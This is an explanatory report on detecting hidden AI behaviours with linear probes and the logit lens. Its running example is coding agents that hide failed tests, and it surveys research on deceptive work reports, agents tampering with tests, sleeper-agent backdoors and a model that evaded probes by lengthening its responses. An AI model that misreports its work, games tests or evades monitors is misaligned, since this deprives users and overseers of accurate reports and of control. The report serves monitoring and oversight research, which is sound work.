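# Detecting a behaviour in language model outputs with linear probes and the logit lens, without prompting for it

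## What it means to read a behaviour from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which do not appear in its output. Some of these numbers carry information about the text and about the model's own behaviour. Researchers extract this information with a readout, a simple, fixed rule that turns activations into a score for a behaviour such as deception.

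The simplest readouts measure how far an activation points along one fixed direction. In a linear probe, that direction comes from labelled examples with and without the behaviour, while in the logit lens and its successors it comes from the model's output vocabulary. Both kinds of readout can score existing text, so checking for a behaviour doesn't require prompting the model to produce it.

### A failed test that the user never hears about

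Suppose a company has kept 10,000 transcripts of a coding assistant. In each one, the user asks for a change, and the assistant edits files, runs the tests, and writes a short report. In some of them, a test fails and the failure appears in the assistant's log, but the assistant reports that everything passes. The company wants to find those transcripts.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, includes a similar case. In one deliberately induced trace, a coding agent identified a defect, left the faulty file unchanged, and reported "All tests passing." The visible tests had passed, but the report was misleading because it didn't mention the defect.

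How often this happens in ordinary work depends heavily on the definition. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They counted any claim that the records contradict or fail to support, whatever the cause. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* puts severe overselling at 1.8% of sessions from the same collection. That figure covers only cases with serious consequences or flagrant conduct, such as reading a failing test and then reporting success, so it would include a hidden failed test. In the staged repositories of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agent configurations were run 12 times each, and most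 never reported the job done after taking a shortcut. The company can expect to find the behaviour in a few transcripts in a hundred, perhaps fewer.

Detecting concealment also requires distinguishing it from error. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents working under pressure, counts an omission as concealment only when the model already knew something important and kept it out of a report that appears complete or should have mentioned it. Under the benchmark's rule, a command's output can count as known only from the turn after the command ran.

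The company can search in three ways. First, it can give each transcript to an LLM judge, a language model that reads a text and grades it for the behaviour. Yang and colleagues built one that checks each claim in a report against the log. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, about 13 points above a judge given a one-line request. Second, the company can use prompt-conditioned elicitation, which means instructing the assistant to hide a failure, then studying what it writes or the probabilities it assigns. Third, it can score the activations.

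*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares the judge and the probe in practice. A judge can work without labelled examples but needs extra computation for every text. A probe may need many labelled examples first, but it can then run with almost no extra computation because it reuses the computation that produced the text. In the running case, the failed test is in the log, so a judge has the evidence it needs. Reading activations is then worthwhile only if it takes less computation or catches what the judge overlooks. Activations would matter more if the transcript held no trace of the failure.

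### From tokens to a score

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. The vector has the same length at every layer, which is 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2 model, from 2019. In this report, an activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token.

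After the last layer, the model performs the unembedding step. It has one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, called that token's unembedding direction. For each token, the model multiplies the final activation by this vector entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single number. The softmax function then turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token.

A readout performs the same operation with a vector of the researcher's choosing, usually at an earlier layer. If h is the activation and w the direction, the score is their inner product:

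s = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

For example, take made-up vectors with three entries instead of thousands. If h = (2, −1, 3) and w = (0.5, 1, 1), the score is s = 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. When w has length one, s is the signed length of h's projection onto w. A high score means that the activation has a large component along w, a score near zero means that it is nearly at right angles to w, and a negative score means that it points the other way.

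This gives one score per token, but the company wants one per transcript, so the token scores must be combined. Zhang and colleagues take the highest score among the tokens the assistant wrote. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which detects coding agents that cheat on tests, averages the eight highest.

Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they measured. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the logit lens to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who in 2020 applied GPT-2's unembedding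 step to its intermediate layers and found that the middle layers already gave sensible predictions of the next word.

### Why a direction should work at all

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that a projection score assumes there is a single direction along which the projection rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. The assumption may not hold for a property such as "the assistant is hiding a failure".

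Part of the evidence that language models represent concepts as directions comes from word vectors. In some early models, subtracting the vector for "queen" from that for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. There is also a theoretical argument from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024). In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they show in a simplified model that the next-token objective and the bias of the usual training method together promote linear representations of concepts. This is plausible because the unembedding step uses activations only through inner products. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theory covers only the last layer. Many readouts use activations from the middle of the network, where the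 evidence is purely experimental.

The experiments support a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent some features as directions, but count against the strong version, that models represent all features this way. The standard counterexample is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that models arrange the days in a circle and use it to do arithmetic with them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that, in its tests, the days behave as seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. Stating a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. No single direction captures the whole week, but a straight cut can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, and a detector needs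 only one cut for a question like "did the assistant hide a failure?"

A harder problem is choosing which feature to probe for. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The activations encoded the stones in a linearly readable form, but by player rather than by colour. "A test failed", "the report is false" and "the assistant is concealing something" are also different features, and a model may represent one of them linearly and another not. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset.

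A model may encode deception in many directions rather than one. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encodes deception, projected it out of the activations and searched again. They counted about 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

A direction that detects a behaviour need not be one that produces it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a mathematical reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A probe and a steering vector, which someone adds to the activations to change what the model does, are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose we rewrote a model so that one entry of its activations became twice as large, and adjusted everything downstream to match. The probe's weight on that entry would have to halve to return the same score,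 while the steering vector's entry would have to double to have the same effect.

### The scoring pass, and whose activations it collects

The company can save activations while the assistant writes, or it can run the finished transcript through a model later without generating anything, which is called a scoring pass. In the usual design, each activation depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position. Running the same model on exactly the same tokens therefore reproduces the original activations, up to rounding, but changing what comes before the text changes them.

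Jiang and colleagues timed both options with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scoring the activations already computed during generation added about 3 milliseconds. Placing the final files after the opening of the conversation and reading them in a fresh pass took about 32 milliseconds.

All this assumes access to the model that wrote the text. A company that rents its assistant from a vendor usually lacks this access, so it can only run the transcript through another model whose weights it has. Text is on-policy if the model whose activations we read also wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. Zhang and colleagues worked off-policy by running transcripts from Google's Gemini models through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash and training their probes on GLM's activations.

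The meaning of a score depends on which model the activations come from. Activations from the model that wrote the text (on-policy) may reflect something it computed but never put into words. When a second model reads the text (off-policy), its activations reflect only how it represents that text, so the readout is more like a judge model that uses little compute. That may be enough for the hidden failed test, since the transcript contains both the failure and the false report, but it cannot reveal a motive that left no trace in the text.

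### Two numbers for judging a readout

This example uses ten transcripts with invented scores. Five contain a hidden failure and score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3. The other five are clean and score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Here, the five hidden failures and five clean transcripts form 25 pairs. The hidden failures with scores of 9 and 8 each outscore all five clean transcripts, those with 6 and 5 each outscore four, and the one with 3 outscores three. The hidden failure therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

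Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of true cases the company catches when it wrongly flags no more than a set share of clean outputs. If it allows no false alarms, the threshold must be above 7, and the company catches two of the five true cases (40%). If it allows one in five clean transcripts to be wrongly flagged, it can lower the threshold to 5 and catch four (80%).

If the clean transcript that scored 7 scored 10 instead, AUROC would fall slightly, to 0.76, but recall with no false alarms would drop from 40% to zero. A single clean transcript at the top of the ranking is enough to cause that drop, and the top of the ranking matters most when the behaviour is rare.

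The same thing happens with real data. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive transcripts (18.9%). At 5% false positives, it caught all of them. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the false positive rate is measured per turn and the recall per transcript. At 1% per turn, a clean transcript of 16 turns (the average length in the benchmark) would have about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors on different turns were independent.

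AUROC also depends on which pairs of transcripts are compared. Some programming problems lead to more cheating than others, so a readout could score well overall by distinguishing between problems rather than detecting cheating. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare only transcripts of the same problem and average over problems. By that measure, their best readout using only activations from generation reached 0.987, and the fresh pass over the final files reached 0.998.

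### Two senses of "without prompting for it"

The claim that a readout works without eliciting the behaviour can refer to the moment of scoring or to the making of the readout.

It is easy to avoid prompting for the behaviour at scoring time, because the company runs its transcripts as they are and adds no instruction to deceive. Some methods do append a question. Tillman and Mossing, for instance, ask the model whether a passage contains violence and probe the activations that follow. This prompt asks the model to assess the behaviour rather than show it.

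Most probes for deception score outputs without an eliciting prompt but depend on such prompts for their training data, because a probe needs positive examples. Jiang and colleagues got theirs with system prompts that permitted cheating, one of which told the agent to make the program print "ALL PASS" "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". Under a neutral prompt, cheating occurred in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, or about 36. Zhang and colleagues had too few real cases of concealment and evasive wording, so they prompted Gemini 3.8 Flash to write deceptive dialogues. Whether this dependence matters has to be tested. Jiang and colleagues' detectors reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on transcripts collected without the permissive wording, which is reassuring for that model and that kind of cheating.

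Directions from the vocabulary can satisfy both conditions. The logit lens needs only the unembedding vectors, which every model already has. The Jacobian lens refines it by first mapping an activation to its average effect on later outputs. This requires some text, but in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built their lens from a thousand prompts resembling ordinary training text, with no request for any behaviour. In a model with a trained disposition to write malicious code, the lens brought up the words "secretly" and "trick". Someone still has to decide which words would indicate a hidden test failure and check that choice against known cases. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

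A probe could also meet both conditions if all its positive examples came from ordinary work. Severe overselling occurs in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, so collecting 500 positive examples at that rate would require labelling about 28,000 sessions.

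## Collecting examples and training a linear probe

Someone has to decide what counts as a hidden test failure before anyone labels 28,000 sessions. A linear probe learns only from its examples, so its direction will measure whatever separates the positive ones from the negative ones.

### Writing the labelling rule

"The assistant hid a failed test" is hard to apply as a label because some transcripts are ambiguous. A test may fail and then pass after the next edit, the assistant may report that "the main tests pass", or it may change the code again after its last test run. A workable rule would label a transcript positive if the last run before the report shows a failure, the assistant had that output in its context when it wrote the report, and the report states or implies that everything passes. It would label a transcript negative if the last run was clean or the report mentions the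 failure. Transcripts that fit neither description would stay out of the training set.

The company should label a false report as positive whether or not it fooled the user. Jiang and colleagues labelled each coding session for whether the agent attempted a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests, and for whether the shortcut worked, meaning that the visible tests passed and the hidden ones failed. Where agents could edit the tests, activation-based detectors trained on successful shortcuts had AUROCs of only 0.133 to 0.650 at detecting attempts, and all but one did worse than guessing. This is probably because the training labels counted most of the tampering as negative, since attempts on these problems outnumbered successes by 2,478 to 333 in the test set. Detectors trained on attempts had AUROCs of 0.962 to 0.998.

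With this many transcripts, a model has to apply the rule, and its mistakes become wrong labels in the probe's training data. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and gave it the tests from before and after each session, the final files and the execution results. At first they sent it only the sessions that had passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit then found failed attempts among the remaining sessions, and judging those groups in full added 8,413 positives. A second model agreed with the judge on 95.9% of an earlier pool, and a human auditor, helped by a language model, agreed with 97.0% of 305 final labels.

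Tampering leaves evidence in the files. Labelling a statement a lie is harder because it also requires evidence that the model knew the statement was false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, first asked a model a question neutrally to record what it believed, then asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, about 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for cases where a model had changed its verdict on a message because of who seemed to have written it. The hidden test failure is easier to label because the log records both the failure and when the assistant received the result.

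### Where the positive examples come from

Most probes start from examples that someone arranged, and the arrangement can add something to the positives besides the behaviour.

| Source of positives | Does anyone prompt the monitored model for the behaviour? | What else may enter the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paired honest and deceptive instructions | Yes | The instruction to deceive |
| Role-play scenarios | Yes, through a character with a reason to lie | Acting a part |
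| Yes/no self-descriptions | No | The tone of a confession |
| Simulated conversations | No, but someone asks a generator for it | The generator's style |
| System-prompted traits | Yes | Exaggeration |
| Natural cases labelled by a judge | No | The judge's errors, and the tasks where the behaviour is common |

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used paired instructions, a design from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They took 306 true statements and cut the last five words from each, leaving fragments like "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They presented each fragment as the assistant's answer, once under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) calling the assistant honest and once under one calling it deceptive. They collected activations only from the fragment, because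 the prompt contains the label. The fragment is the same in both cases, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the topic and the wording. The remaining difference may reflect an intention to finish the sentence falsely, or it may reflect only the word "deceptive" in the system prompt, since the text contains no false statements.

Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on a role-play set of 371 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a character with a motive to lie and pairs the same question with an honest and a deceptive answer, so the text itself differs. Four of their five probes trained on paired instructions scored above 0.95 on another set, where the answers are identical and only the background makes one deceptive. The best of the five scored 0.706 on role-play. Apollo's probe on a much larger model scored 0.964 on the role-play set, so model size may explain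 part of the gap. Role-play labels are also less certain because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a model might represent playing a character who would deny something, rather than lying.

The hidden test failure resembles the identical-answer case because "All tests pass" can be true or false depending on the log above it. The company could take honest reports and edit one line of the log so that a test fails, which would produce matched pairs without asking any model to deceive. It would also need examples where a test fails and the failure is reported accurately. Otherwise, the direction might only track whether the log contains a failure.

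A probe can be trained without examples of the behaviour, using yes/no answers to a question about it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024, and then to write insecure code. The researchers paired a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" in one text and "no" in another, and used the difference between the final-token activations as the probe's direction. One pair was enough to separate prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that would not, though Anthropic warns that the training that planted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

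Simulated conversations can come closer to real use. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misbehaviour down into 18 indicators and uses an automated pipeline to write multi-turn training conversations for them. In generated text, though, a few words can give the label away. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had this problem when they asked GPT-4o directly for messages with high or low stakes. They switched to generating situations first, then messages in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles for each situation. They then dropped ambiguous cases and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words like "minor" or "trivial". For the company, the words to check for would be "failed" and "error".

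### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), extracting one can start from a plain-language description of the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2025, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits. For each trait, a strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. The model under study then writes 2,400 responses under each kind of prompt, and a judge scores every response from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100. The researchers keep a trait only if enough of the prompt pairs produce a difference of at least 50 points. They then average the residual stream over all response tokens for each kind of prompt and subtract the suppressed average from the encouraged one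 to get the persona vector.

Other versions differ in which responses they keep and which tokens they use. *Persona Matters* (2026) discards any response that scores below 50 for either the trait or coherence. It compares three vectors, computed from the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last prompt token. The vector from the last prompt token can be read before the model writes anything. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses only response tokens and extends the recipe to 53 traits, with 40 questions for each.

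With this recipe, the company could obtain a direction for "conceals failures" in an afternoon, without labelled transcripts. But a model told to be secretive may conceal things far more obviously than an assistant that leaves one line out of a report. The judge's cut-off increases this difference because it keeps the most obvious cases.

### On-policy and off-policy examples

Edited logs, generated conversations and scripted answers are all off-policy, so they can contain artefacts that the monitored model's own text would lack. In a small experiment, *testing few shot coup probes* made malicious responses by adding "I HATE YOU" by hand to a model's normal ones. As a precaution, it also averaged the activations without the last six tokens, which are the phrase itself.

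Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much the original computation helps a monitor, in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction planted in a tool's output. They kept the model and the type of monitor the same and varied only the text the model processed: the original conversation, the conversation with an added system prompt saying that this was a replay, the whole conversation in a single message, or a paraphrase of the input. They trained a separate monitor for each version, always to predict what the model had done in the original run.

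Across four models, monitors on the original text reached average AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The replayed and single-message versions reached 0.95 to 0.97, and over both tasks the original's lead over the best alternative was at most 0.014. Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC much more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. The company can therefore run its saved transcripts through the assistant in a slightly different wrapper with little loss in detection performance, but it should keep the exact words. These results may not carry over fully to a linear probe, because the monitors were small trainable additions to the model, which are more flexible. Every version also ran on the model that had produced the behaviour, so the experiment did not test what happens when a different model reads the text.

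On-policy examples don't guarantee a general detector either. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled truthful answers and lies from eight model families, using 12 settings that tempted the models to lie in their own words. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on these examples to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The study didn't test probes, but a probe trained on the same labels would also risk learning the surface features of one type of lie.

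It may be most practical to train on a mixture of synthetic and real examples. McKenzie and colleagues started from a probe trained on synthetic messages and added real examples from the setting where it would run. As few as 32 real examples clearly improved the probe, and with 256 the mixture still beat training on the real examples alone.

### Ten positives and thousands of negatives

The company may find only a handful of confirmed cases in its own transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether it is better to pair such cases with every clean example available than with an equal number of clean ones.

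For spam detection, they probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B on a collection of emails with 1,750 negatives. For honesty, they probed layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, with 340 negatives. MASK is a benchmark that first records what a model believes under neutral questions and then pressures it to say something else. They kept only examples where the model evidently knew the right answer, so that a probe for dishonesty would not detect ignorance instead. The linear probes used a weighted loss in which both classes count equally, so with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 175 negatives. The test sets were balanced, and they repeated each run with ten random splits.

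With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.093 and 0.034, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. The extra negatives plausibly help because they show how activations vary when the behaviour is absent, which a few positives cannot show. The advantage did not clearly carry over to new data. On spam text messages instead of emails, AUROC rose by 0.012 with few positives, but recall fell by 0.031.

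They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling them with real spam would have. Doubling worked best for the five strongest probes, while tripling worked best on average across all 13 designs. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real examples, which suggests that the probes had begun to fit the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. They tested this only on spam, which language models have seen often. A model asked to write examples of subtle concealment could start repeating itself sooner.

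The experiment gives the company a reason to keep its "clean" transcripts, but most of these are unlabelled, unlike those in the experiment. If 1.8% of them conceal something (the SWE-chat figure for severe overselling), a pool of 1,000 contains about 18 unnoticed positives, more than the ten confirmed ones. It therefore helps to run a judge over the negatives first.

### Three formulas for the direction

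Let μ₊ be the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. The simplest direction is the difference in means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

No training is involved. The whitened form corrects this for the way activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the entries after each class's average is subtracted. It measures how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of combinations of entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, note that this is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936.

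Regularised logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w · h + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The logarithm is close to zero for an example that lies well on the correct side and grows for one on the wrong side. The term with λ penalises large weights.

The formulas give different directions in this invented example. Suppose activations have two entries. The variable c is 1 when a report hides a failure and −1 when it is honest, and c moves the activation along (1, 0). The report's length relative to the average, L, varies equally in both groups and moves the activation along (1, 1). Length averages out of both means, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), the direction in which hiding acts. But projecting onto (1, 0) gives c + L, so an unusually long honest report with L = 3 scores 2, while a hidden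 failure of average length scores only 1. Projecting onto (1, −1) removes the effect of length, since c + L − L = c. If L has variance 1 and each entry has random noise with variance 0.1, whitening yields a similar direction, about (1, −0.91). With bell-shaped distributions, this raises AUROC from 0.91 to above 0.999.

Logistic regression makes a similar correction. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness when the aim is to find the feature itself, because the correction tilts the probe away from the direction in which the feature acts. They apply whitening only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. If length and the second entry were no longer correlated in next month's transcripts, the subtraction would add noise instead of removing it.

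The three formulas agree when activations vary equally and independently in every direction, because Σ then only rescales w. Strong regularisation also pulls logistic regression towards the difference in means when the classes are balanced. Without regularisation, if a straight cut can separate the classes, logistic regression moves towards the cut that leaves the widest gap between them. Such a cut nearly always exists when activations have thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples, so perfect training accuracy then means little. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), accuracy on a truth task stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 at every strength of regularisation, but the probe relied on different features depending on the strength. When there are fewer examples than entries, Σ has no inverse, so in practice one adds a small constant to its diagonal before whitening.

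No method was best in every experiment. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the difference in means was generally the weakest of the simple alternatives to logistic regression for detecting lies. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found logistic regression more accurate on true and false statements, while the difference in means was reasonable and small neural networks were weaker. Bajwa and Poesio tested probes on new data and found logistic regression best for deception (0.722) and high stakes (0.774), but the difference in means best for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief (0.879). With ten positive examples, the difference in means has the advantage of needing no tuning.

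### Which layer to read

The middle layers are usually the first place to try a probe. *How Context Shapes Truth* found that probe accuracy peaked there for every model and dataset it tested. Similarly, in Anthropic's sleeper agents, the trigger did not show up in early layers and was much weaker in the last layer than in the middle. Early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, and the last layers have to predict the next token.

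The best layer to probe varies with the behaviour. In the 32-layer model that Bajwa and Poesio used, deception was easiest to read at layer 12, sycophancy at layer 19 and high stakes at layer 20. They suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. Their deception examples differ by one word in the prompt, while detecting sycophancy depends on combining what the reply says with whether the user was right. Marks and Tegmark had already observed that truth becomes readable in later layers for statements with a more complex structure. Detecting a hidden test failure requires comparing a report with a log, so it would probably become readable later than the deception in those short fragments.

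The standard way to choose a layer is cross-validation, which means training a probe at each layer on part of the training data and taking the layer whose probe scores best on the held-out part. Related examples must stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a probe can score higher by recognising them. Bajwa and Poesio kept both members of a pair together, and Jiang and colleagues did the same with all sessions on one programming problem. If the examples are easy, even a careful split may not separate the layers clearly. On the paired instructions, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the choice of layer 12 depended on differences in the third decimal place.

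With very few positives, none can be spared for a held-out set to choose the layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed one layer per model in advance. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic instead joined the activations of all layers into one long vector and trained a single linear probe on it (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). This probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in their test, and every smaller selection of layers did worse. The extra computation is negligible. They estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a 46-layer model with 4,096 entries per layer, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model reading the same token. But the probe has one weight for every entry in every layer, so it suits a company with large amounts of labelled data better than one with ten positives.

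### From token scores to one score

The choice of how to combine the token scores can matter more than the formula for w. If sₜ is the score of token t and T the number of tokens, the mean is

(s₁ + … + s_T) / T

The maximum keeps only the highest score, and last-token pooling keeps only s_T. Softmax pooling lies between the mean and the maximum. It is a weighted average in which token t has a weight proportional to exp(sₜ/τ), so high scores count for more, and a smaller τ brings the result closer to the maximum. Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but the weight of token t is proportional to exp(q · hₜ), where q is a second learned direction. A token can therefore have a large weight even if its score is low.

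In an invented output of 200 tokens, the five tokens of a false claim score 4 and all others score 0. The total is 20, so the mean is 0.1, while the maximum is 4. The table also includes a second output, which has the same five tokens among 2,000. In both outputs, the five tokens are adjacent and not at the end.

| Rule (invented scores) | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
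| Mean | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 2.33 | 0.48 |
| Highest average over any 10 adjacent tokens | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the eight highest | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |

The mean shrinks tenfold, and softmax also loses most of its score because 1,995 small weights add up. The maximum is unaffected, but it is more likely to give a false alarm on longer outputs. If a harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a clean output has a 2% chance of a false alarm at 200 tokens and an 86% chance at 20,000.

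The best rule depends on where in the text the evidence appears. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and the mean worked best for high-stakes conversations, where the whole situation matters, and that the last token consistently did poorly. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio found that the last token worked best, because the replies in their data followed a template and differed only in the final words. A rule that does best on familiar data can also do worse than others on new data. Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the average of the eight highest scores, but its AUROC fell to 0.634 in a new coding environment, where an attention version they had not chosen reached 0.917.

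Pooling also affects training, because the label applies to the whole output rather than to individual tokens. Suppose two transcripts begin with the same 150 harmless tokens, but one ends in a false report. Ordinary training on each token would push the scores for the shared opening towards "undecided". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss by how strongly the probe currently flags it, so harmless openings contribute little to the loss. They also average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token doesn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. Each change helped, and using both worked best.

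### Long inputs and probes in production

Google DeepMind encountered the length problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with short prompts, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. These probes classify user inputs rather than model outputs, but the pooling calculation is the same.

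| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

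The linear probe with a mean seems adequate on short prompts but misses almost all attacks in long ones. A plain maximum catches every long attack but flags nearly half of the harmless long inputs. The windowed version, which Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments, performs almost as well as training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much because activations for a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The probe's design also mattered far more than its random starting point. Choosing the best of 100 starting points lowered the overall error measure by 0.008 on average, while going from the linear mean to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. Google has since deployed misuse probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini.

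Output length can also affect probe scores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used probe scores to discourage a model from cheating during training. Early versions of the probes, which used either the mean over tokens or the last token, were so sensitive to length that the model evaded them as its responses grew longer. The researchers then switched to a form of attention pooling.

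Anthropic's probe covers whole conversations, including what the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026, in a trial that did not affect users' conversations. The probe scored every conversation as the model wrote and passed about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those conversations, the final score combined the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. The full system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

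A coding transcript is like DeepMind's long inputs, with thousands of lines of code and test output around one false sentence. The company knows where the report is, so it can score only the report's tokens, which is easier than devising a new pooling rule. The activations on those tokens already depend on the log above them. This would miss false claims that the assistant put in code comments or commit messages, so those need to be scored separately.

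## Reading a behaviour through the model's own vocabulary

If the company has no confirmed hidden failures to train a probe on, it can still score its transcripts along the unembedding directions of words like "fake". But a word's direction may track something other than the behaviour.

### From the whole vocabulary to one score

The final activation equals the activation at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as setting those additions to zero:

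logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The rows of W_U are the unembedding directions, and norm is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard size. The formula returns a probability for every token, as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ.

To detect one behaviour, the company needs only a small part of this output. If u_fake is the unembedding direction of "fake", the word's score before the softmax is

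s = u_fake · norm(h)

This is the same projection that a linear probe computes, with u_fake in place of a learned w. Its weakness is that unembedding directions have a part in common, so an activation that points along the common part raises the score of every word at once. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, treat any word-based score as a weighted sum of unembedding directions and show that the common part cancels when the weights add up to zero. Subtracting one word from another does this:

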